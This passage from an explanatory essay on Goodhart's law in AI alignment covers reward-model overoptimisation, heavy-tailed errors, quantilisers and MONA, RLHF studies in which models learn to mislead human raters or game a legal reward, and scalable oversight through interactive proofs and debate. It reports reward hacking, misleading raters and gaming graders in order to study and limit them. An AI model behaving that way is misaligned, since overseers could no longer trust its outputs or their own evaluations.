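The winner's score increasingly overstates how good the winner is, but V never falls. Garrabrant, cited by Arbital, points out that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in such a case. If a hospital searched a million rotas, the one it picked would be worse than its score suggested, but the hospital would still be better off than if it had searched fewer. If every measure worked like this, the fourth premise would be true but fairly harmless.

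The result depends on the error being equally large for good and bad options. Arbital gives an example where the errors differ. Five options are really worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. All the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. But picking the highest estimate means choosing a bad option about nine times in ten, because only the bad options have errors large enough to produce very high estimates. The chosen option is worth about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for one picked at random.

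*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have a higher average score but the scores of wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. When both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

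Suppose the scores of right answers average one point higher than those of wrong answers and have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is at about 3,000 samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but at about seven if it is 1.5. The formula is only an approximation, but a developer who slightly misjudged how much the scores of wrong answers vary could misestimate the turning point by a factor of hundreds.

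### Rare but enormous errors

V can also fall when errors are independent of it, if a few of them are very large. Suppose U equals V except that a recording fault adds 10 points to the score of one rota in every thousand, on average. With ten rotas, the hospital will probably see no faulty score, and the winner's V averages 1.5. With 100 rotas, it averages 2.3. With 1,000 rotas, there is a 63% chance that a rota wins because of the fault, and the average drops to about 1.4.

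If the hospital draws 10,000 rotas, about ten will have the fault, and the winner will be the best of those ten, with a V of about 1.5. V stops falling because all the leading rotas now have the same error. But if a second fault added 100 points to one rota in a million, and a third added 1,000 points to one in a billion, each larger search would bring in a new error that outweighed V again.

Statisticians call an error distribution of this second kind *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential, e⁻ᵗˣ. A normal distribution has light tails because its extreme values become rare much faster. Suppose a rota has a U of 20. If V and the error are both standard normals, each most likely contributes 10 points. If V is still normal but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², an error above 20 happens once in 400 rotas, while a V above 10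 happens less than once in 10²³. The error then almost certainly accounts for the whole score, and V is probably about average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version, assuming that V and the error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with V's, selecting for ever higher U brings the average V back to its value without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V keeps growing.

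El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish three degrees of failure. In their examples of the first two, V is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1:

- *Weak.* With an exponential error, V rises to a plateau. More selection does no good and no harm.
- *Strong.* With a power-law error, such as one that exceeds x with probability proportional to 1/x³, V rises and then drops.
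- *Infinite.* If the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options, V can fall without limit.

Under strong Goodhart, the hospital ends up with a rota no better than a random one, because an error independent of V favours neither good nor bad rotas. A disastrous result requires the error to be linked to V. This could easily happen in a hospital, since the rotas that drive away the most patients may also have the most misleading recorded averages.

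The shape of the error distribution can matter more than how closely U usually tracks V. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.99, which would look excellent in most tests. If the errors have power-law tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that people should not select more strictly than the top 14%. If the errors are normally distributed, their rough condition allows people to select as strictly as about the top one in 50 billion. Both estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors, but no constant of ordinary size would close such a large gap.

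*Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how fast V changes under best-of-n. With normal errors, extra samples keep raising V, but each further improvement takes far more samples than the last. With heavy-tailed errors, extra samples lower V beyond a peak, and V returns to average faster the heavier the tail. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the paper's formula gives an average V of only about 0.08 for the best of 1,000 rotas, compared with 2.3 for normal errors. The best of 100,000 would average about 0.008.

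Kwa and colleagues ran preliminary tests of whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They used two openly available reward models to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 outputs from a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the reward models greatly overrated. The strings they found were so improbable that a language model would have to move about 13 nats to include one in every hundred answers, which would raise its average score by only about 0.02.

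This is mildly reassuring about those two models, which are small by current standards. A sample of 30,000 outputs can't contain many of the one-in-a-million errors that a harder search would find. Kwa and colleagues get their favourable results by assuming that errors are independent of V, but they think real errors probably aren't.

### What happened in experiments

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the *gold* score, served as V. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in each pair scored higher. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward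 models, whose score served as U.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. This is overoptimisation. If d is the square root of KL, and α and β are constants for a given reward model, the gold score gained approximately

- d(α − βd) under best-of-n
- d(α − β ln d) under reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data with n up to 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

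If U had differed from the gold score only by normally distributed noise, as in the hospital calculation, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the noise was not normal or other kinds of Goodhart's law applied.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. GPT-4 acted as the judge, so again no person measured V directly.

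In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the limit on KL, they find that the largest possible gain in V grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

When K is small, optimising harder can get more out of the reward model. Once K passes roughly ln M, the data can't guide further optimisation, which brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. The theory treats the values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, so comparisons show which of the answers they cover are good but give no information about the others.

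They tested the part of the formula that involves M. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which also supplied the gold scores. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the n at which best-of-n achieved the highest gold score. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak when the comparisons had no noise, and 95% to 96% when added noise reversed about a third of them.

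Plain ln M fitted almost as well in most of the tests, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy comparisons. The data therefore clearly show that returns diminish, but they don't firmly establish the square root. If the square root is right, doubling the gain that 600 comparisons support would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

In these experiments, a large model again stood in for people, so the results measure how well small models imitate a large one, and the large model's mistakes count as correct. Aouad and colleagues also selected among answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one. They name human preferences and training as the next things to test.

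Overoptimisation is also not inevitable. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and paired each true reward with imperfect versions of it. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They explain the difference geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and U and V each point in a direction within it. If the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, moving towards higher U at first raises V too. Eventually the path hits a side of the shape and has to slide along it, and sliding in the direction that is best for U may lower V. A hospital hits a side when it has no spare staff hours left. Until then it can use spare hours to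 shorten waits, but afterwards it has to take the hours from something else.

### Ways to limit optimisation

If too much pressure is the problem, an obvious remedy is to apply less. Developers commonly do this with a *KL penalty*, training the model to maximise

average U − β × KL,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty made it stop moving sooner without giving a better gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

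Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely when U is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an answer scoring over a million once in 10¹² attempts. If the trained model gives such an answer once in every 10,000, its average score rises by at least 100, but V hardly improves. The penalty is tiny, because the other 9,999 answers are unchanged and KL is only about 0.002 nats. If U were a standard normal, scores that high would be so rare that the same change would raise KL to about 50 million nats.

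Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist but not that training would find one, and they think it probably wouldn't. Limiting how high U can go would also prevent this failure. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. They prove that this limits how far the average U can rise for a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also show that best-of-n is fairly safe from runaway scores, because U grows only as a power of ln n. Their guarantees rule out absurd values of U but don't ensure that V improves.

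*Early stopping* can guarantee that V never falls, provided the developer doesn't underestimate the angle between U and V. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the developer knows an upper limit on this angle. Their method stops training when U is rising so slowly, relative to how much the policy is changing, that some V within the limit would start to fall. It prevented every drop in V in their experiments. But because it had to allow for the worst possible V, it usually stopped too soon and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

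A *quantiliser*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, starts with a distribution of options that people trust, such as the rotas that experienced managers write. It picks at random from the top fraction q by score instead of looking for the best option. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A randomly chosen apple is probably fine, even though nobody has checked each one.

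*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes explicit in its definition that a quantiliser picks an option with probability at most P(x)/q, where P(x) is the option's probability in the trusted distribution. The chance of any kind of disaster therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q. If q is 0.01 and one in a million of the managers' rotas is disastrous, the quantiliser picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times. This holds even if every disastrous rota has a top score and no one knows what makes a rota disastrous. But if one in 50 of the managers' rotas were disastrous, the limit would be 100/50, or 2, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

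Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, because it raises the probability of any option by a factor of at most n. The best of 100 rotas drawn from the managers' distribution therefore has the same limit as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Both methods need a trustworthy distribution, which is hard to find. Managers have not written enough rotas to show that disasters are as rare as one in a million, and an AI model trained to imitate the managers might make mistakes they never would.

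*Myopic optimisation* shortens the time horizon over which training rewards a system's actions, but doesn't limit how strongly training selects among them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final result strengthens every step that led to it, including steps whose purpose nobody understood. *MONA* (2025) instead bases each step's reward only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, so later results don't affect that reward.

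Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training may teach it to write tests that are easy to pass, because these lead to high scores later. Under *MONA*, it is rewarded for easy tests only if the overseer approves of them. The model can still cheat within one step, such as by writing a test that only looks thorough, but *MONA* treats this as an easier problem to solve. However, training no longer teaches the model good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. The method also relies on the overseer's judgement, and optimising for human judgement has other problems.

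### Can anyone know when to stop?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. That point depends on the tail of the error, which no one can calculate without an exact statement of V. For general-purpose AI, they consider strong Goodhart a plausible default because people's preferences have many aspects that U can miss. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early with a margin of safety or restricting the model's capacity.

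No formula can reveal the breaking point without information about V, but people can often measure V without being able to define it. A hospital could use rotas selected at several levels of optimisation pressure, follow its patients for a year, and see whether care was still improving. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest using expensive expert judgements to estimate how far U and V diverge. There is also little evidence that strong Goodhart is the default, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

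Measurement has two weaknesses, though. It covers only the levels of pressure people have tried, and a rare error may first appear at the next level. In the recording fault example, results from searches of 10 and 100 rotas would have encouraged the hospital to try 1,000. Measurement also requires people to recognise a bad solution. Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall because they had a gold model. With a 40-year plan, or a rota whose harm nobody notices, V could fall without any sign in the data.

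One difficulty with the proposal from Maier and colleagues is that a developer who can't locate the breaking point also can't tell how large a margin of safety would be enough. A quantiliser avoids this problem because its guarantee depends on the trusted distribution, not on the tail of the error.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimisation would restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where hard optimisation is harmless, and does not expect the safety benefit to justify this. It considers a limited planning horizon more promising, because agents would still perform well over short periods.

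How much people lose by imposing a limit depends on what they want from the system. In the hospital calculation with normal errors, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would give an average V of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. A hospital that only needs a good rota could reasonably accept this small loss in exchange for protection against errors that might turn out to be heavy-tailed.

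Quantilising sacrifices much more when people want a solution that nobody would have thought of. A quantiliser that drew on human play with q = 0.01 would have played AlphaGo's 1-in-10,000 move 37 at most once in a hundred games. Go didn't need such caution, because winning was what people wanted and everyone could see who had won. A health ministry that hopes for an equally original 40-year plan has neither advantage. A strict limit would probably exclude the plan it hopes for, but without a limit the ministry might get a plan that scores just as well because of an error.

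## When human approval is the objective

A hospital that distrusts formulas could have a manager approve or reject each rota the system proposes, so that U becomes the manager's approval. This covers much that a formula would leave out, because the manager will reject a rota with no anaesthetist at night even if nobody wrote that rule down. But approval differs from V wherever the manager makes a mistake, and selecting for approval also selects for rotas the manager wrongly approves.

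### Selecting from 1,000 rotas

Suppose the system proposes 1,000 rotas. Of these, 600 are sound, 300 have a flaw the manager can see, such as an empty shift, and 100 have a flaw the manager can't see, such as a pattern of shifts that will exhaust the nurses within two months. The manager rejects the 300 and approves the other 700. The share of bad rotas falls from 40% to 14%, so the review was well worth doing. But the manager can't see any of the remaining flaws, so reading the 700 again would not remove them.

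The hospital needs only one rota and will probably choose the one that looks best. If rotas with hidden flaws look just like sound ones, the chance of choosing a bad one is still 14%. But a hidden flaw can make a rota look better. For example, a rota that doesn't account for exhaustion has no hours set aside for rest, so it can cover every shift and fit in every request for leave.

Suppose the manager scores each approved rota on how good it looks. The scores for sound rotas are normally distributed, and the scores for rotas with hidden flaws have the same spread but average one standard deviation higher.

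| Rotas the hospital keeps | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Share with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 10% |
| All that the manager approves | 600 | 0 | 100 | 14% |
| Marks at least 1 standard deviation above the sound average | 95 | 0 | 50 | 34% |
| Marks at least 2 standard deviations above it | 14 | 0 | 16 | 54% |

The best-looking rota has a hidden flaw about 78% of the time. The hospital would have done better to pick one of the original 1,000 at random, since only 40% of those had any flaw.

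Training on approval can have a similar effect over many rounds. Suppose each round makes a kind of rota more common in proportion to how often the manager approves it. If the manager approves sound rotas and rotas with hidden flaws equally often, the ratio stays at six sound rotas to each flawed one. If the manager approves the flawed ones 20% more often, the ratio of flawed to sound rotas grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after ten rounds about half of all rotas are flawed.

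The numbers are invented, and training could also raise approval by improving the rotas. The result depends largely on whether it is easier for a system to learn to be right or to seem right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, worry most about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge in systematically mistaken ways. Their main example is research on whether an AI system is safe. They expect that training on approval will concentrate a system's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

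### The first direct test with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually by way of a reward model. They used two kinds of task:

- *Reading.* The model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. Raters had three minutes and could consult the passage.
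- *Programming.* The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten students who knew the programming language. They earned more for correct verdicts. For each kind of task, they judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers to the reading questions because several people had worked them out without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

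The researchers trained one reading model to score well on a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments, and another to score well on one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial.

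Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their answers more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

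The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate, and raters' false approvals rose much less. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused most of the effect.

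### Criticism and later studies

Other researchers tried to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems with it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The training code also cut the passage so short that, by the researchers' estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

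They then repeated the general-preferences version with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the trained model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three versions and had no human raters, so they did not test whether the improved model also misled people less.

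*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend the design by saying that many developers cut long texts, and that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that can't check the passage, but a weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. Without most of the passage, that model had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward mainly by sounding right.

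The reading experiment therefore shows what can happen when a system can't easily improve its answers but can improve how they look. It is poor evidence about how often ordinary training creates that situation. The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result. They also accept that training on human feedback gives systems an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

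*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in AI assistants. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test about shopping advice, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to 10% for vague qualifications.

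### Rewarding a model for looking like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that did not depend on correctness. A program scored each response on its length and its number of citations and legal terms. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, which is no better than guessing, to 0.072. An automatic score for how lawyerly a response looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

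The fall in accuracy came from missing answers. Before training, the model gave a properly marked answer to 90% of the 320 questions. Afterwards it did so for only about 35, and about 23 of those were right. The reward kept increasing with length past the 256-token response limit, and the instructions asked for the answer at the end, so the model may have run out of tokens before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk say a test with a higher limit would settle this. The lawyerly score also depended almost entirely on length, so its rise mostly shows that the responses got longer.

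No person judged these responses, so the study does not show that the model would have misled anyone. A client who asked a yes-or-no question would probably notice that the response did not answer it. In the rota example, this flaw would be visible, and optimising for human approval would have removed it.

The citations would be harder for a client to judge. In a smaller sample, the trained model's responses contained 12 case names, and all of them passed an automatic check for the form of a real case name. One, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Only a search of a legal database could establish which of the cases exist, and the reward did not depend on whether they did.

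### Systems that aim at the verdict

Suppose the manager overrates rotas with neat, repeating patterns. A system whose goal is to get the manager's highest mark has a reason to make rotas as neat as possible, even if patients get worse care. In effect, it searches for mistakes in the manager's judgement. A system whose goal is good care may know just as much about the manager's preference for neat rotas, but exploiting that preference wouldn't help it achieve that goal.

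Turner, who argued that a trained model need not pursue reward, thinks developers should avoid building systems that aim only for a grader's approval. If such a system is very capable, the grader has to judge every plan it could find correctly. Turner doubts that any grader can do this, whether it is a person, a reward model or a formula inside the system.

He also argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* that systems need not work this way. An agent's values guide its search but are not what it searches for, so they don't have to withstand every misleading plan. For example, a doctor who wants her patients to recover does not look for ways to convince herself that they have recovered. If she realised a habit was making her too optimistic, she would have a reason to correct it.

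Turner does not object to using grades in training, provided the trained system doesn't make the grade its goal. But a manager's approval, like any high training score, is weak evidence of which goal a system has learned. When the manager is wrong, a system that aims at approval gets a higher grade than one that aims to do the task well.

Another objection is that a system with its own idea of good care would also have its own idea of what counts as a mistake. It might regard a plan as an improvement when the people affected would consider it a disaster. Under Turner's proposal, the hospital would also still keep the best-looking of 1,000 rotas, which favours hidden flaws whatever the system aims at.

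### Losing the ground truth

Wen and colleagues knew their raters were getting worse only because the researchers had the correct answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only that approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, and might have concluded that the models had improved.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that when nobody has the right answers, developers miss faults and can't tell whether a change in training fixed a fault or only made it harder to see. He therefore wants to study models that researchers have deliberately given faults, because the right answer is then known. He also wants to examine models' internal workings, which might reveal faults that their behaviour does not.

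Attempts to help raters face the same difficulty. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike explains that a good test of such help needs tasks that are real, that people can't judge unaided, and that someone knows the right answer to. Few tasks meet all three conditions.

Some readers of Hubinger's post were more optimistic. One argued that people can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Another suggested that people could in principle understand anything an AI could think, so the main problem will always be how much work it takes to check.

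The bridge comparison depends on failures being visible and survivable. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science usually corrects its errors through repeated testing. Physicists long believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if people mistakenly judge a powerful AI system to be safe, they could release it before anyone discovers the mistake. A hospital rota falls between these two cases. If a rota exhausts nurses and some resign, managers can learn from it by tracing the resignations back to the rota, but they may blame low pay instead. The point about understanding in principle may be true, but it doesn't help a manager who has to approve a rota by Friday.

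### Four ways to improve the judgement

Skilled raters can notice some flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. If a more experienced manager noticed half of the 100 hidden flaws, the share of bad rotas among those approved would fall from 14% to about 8%. The best-looking rota would still have a hidden flaw about 60% of the time, down from 78%. Better raters therefore help less when the hospital selects strongly for appearance.

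Experts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Three doctors who each caught 30% would together miss 34% if they caught errors independently, but 70% if they all overlooked the same ones. AI reviewers can share blind spots too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI reviewer missed were all omissions.

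Developers often don't report how reliable their raters are. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found that most methods sections gave no figures for agreement between raters. Strong disagreement would show that many raters were wrong, though raters who agree can also be wrong.

**Ratings based on results.** The manager could wait two months before rating a rota, when the nurses' exhaustion would be obvious. When waiting is impractical, a simulation might show the likely results. *RLHS* (2025) compared the usual immediate ratings with ratings from evaluators who had first seen simulated outcomes of an AI consultant's advice. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, the second method produced significantly more useful advice, and users remained highly satisfied.

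This is promising because it removes much of the reward for advice that only sounds good. But the rating then depends on the quality of the forecast. If the simulation left out exhaustion, the manager would miss the same flaw, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may fail when consequences unfold over many stages.

**Spot checks with heavy penalties.** The hospital could investigate a few rotas thoroughly and penalise the system severely for any flaw it finds. Suppose a hidden flaw raises the system's reward by g, the hospital investigates a fraction q of rotas, an investigation finds the flaw with probability d, and the penalty is F. The flaw stops paying, on average, when

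q × d × F > g.

When g is 1 and the hospital investigates one rota in 100, the penalty must exceed 100 if investigators always find the flaw, and about 333 if they find it 30% of the time. If they never find it, no penalty is large enough.

In the legal study, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while a typical response late in training scored about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a reward for correctness would therefore have to exceed about 2 for a short, correct answer to compete. If people checked only one answer in 100 and gave the reward only then, it would have to exceed about 200.

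Spot checks work best when an intensive investigation can reveal the truth. A month of analysis might well show that a rota will exhaust the nurses, but a quick second look by someone with the same blind spots would not. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who sample a few outputs may be misled in the same way as their raters.

**Judging explanations as well as answers.** A manager who asks the system to justify each rota, and rejects those with weak justifications, may still approve bad rotas. Raters in the reading experiment saw an argument with every answer, yet they approved more wrong answers after the model was trained to win their approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the models chose the right answer more often, but their arguments were generally unconvincing and often left raters unsure.

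An explanation helps more if the manager can check it. If the system writes that every nurse has at least 11 hours off before a night shift, the manager can check this against the rota, much as they could check a certificate. If it writes that the rota "balances staff wellbeing with patient need", the manager can only decide whether that sounds right. Rewarding explanations like this would train the system to write more persuasive ones, even if the rotas did not improve.

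## Checking with the help of other AI systems

A manager who can't tell whether the explanation for a rota is sound can still ask questions about it, or have a second AI system look for mistakes. These methods are part of *scalable oversight*, which aims to let weaker evaluators supervise more capable systems. Researchers hope to replace a large question the evaluator can't answer with small ones the evaluator can.

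### Questioning a stronger solver

Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The judge can't see whether this is true, but he can test it:

1. He shows the friend both balls, one in each hand, and then puts them behind his back.
2. He secretly tosses a coin, and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. He shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

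If the colours differ, the friend is right every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the judge is almost certain that the colours differ, although he still can't see them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an *interactive proof* as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of some statement. The verifier should accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones. Unlike someone reading a certificate, the verifier can ask questions that the prover can't predict.

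Random questions greatly extend what a weak verifier can check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the program takes. Adi Shamir proved that these are exactly the problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning an all-powerful prover, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. For example, such a prover could convince a manager that Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends, a claim with no known short certificate.

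The theorem doesn't transfer directly to contracts or rotas. Its proof turns a computation into algebra and tests the result at random points, which requires a full mathematical description of the computation. Chen and colleagues point out that many tasks depend on human judgement, which people can consult but can't fully describe mathematically. If the answer depends on a million judgements all being right, a verifier who questions a single prover may have to check every one.

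They therefore consider tasks whose answer stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements change. One of their protocols then needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements. If the answer tolerates errors in 1% of the judgements, it needs something like a hundred checks, even if the task involves a million judgements.

People also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes these mistakes in its model. Suppose the colour-blind judge misremembers what he did in 1% of rounds and rejects the claim at the first wrong answer. A true claim then survives 20 rounds only 82% of the time. Cutting the test to ten rounds would raise this to 90%, but a false claim would then survive about once in 1,000 tests. Splitting one hard check into many easy ones therefore helps only if each becomes easy enough to offset the extra chances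 of making a mistake.

### Two systems that argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second AI system that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Their debate game has four steps:

1. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which can point out flaws in what the other has said.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
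4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose one of the systems, Alice, tells a hospital manager that a rota is safe. The other, Bob, replies that there is no anaesthetist on Thursday night. Alice names a doctor who is supposed to be on duty, and Bob answers that the doctor's leave starts on Thursday. The manager can settle the disagreement by checking the leave calendar, without judging the whole rota.

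Irving and colleagues illustrate how much debate can help a judge with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes up to a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime. Without Bob, the judge would have to choose a half at random each time, with about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a lie about one number.

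In theory, debate lets a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas checking certificates alone only settles problems in NP. Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE, but Chen and colleagues note that the debate result still holds when the task depends on human judgements.

The judge need not read much, either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the reading in bits. They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means, its two inputs and its result, which takes at most

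log₂(number of steps) + 3

bits. For a calculation with about a billion steps, that is 33 bits.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always judges the final step correctly. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies, and say that the method's usefulness depends on the further claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They leave it to experiments to test whether this holds in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds another condition, citing the idea that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum ability.

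*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, which the comparison with PSPACE leaves out. Even if a perfectly honest strategy exists and wins every debate, a system won't necessarily learn it from the verdicts it receives.

### Errors that everyone knows about and nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. The researchers countered this with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a saved copy of its opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. The copy's answers either commit the opponent to one meaning or expose an inconsistency.

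They couldn't fix another problem, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that N has no prime factors picks a number X and argues:

- N has no prime factor smaller than X.
- N has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but a debater who could reliably identify which one could also factor N. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct proof.

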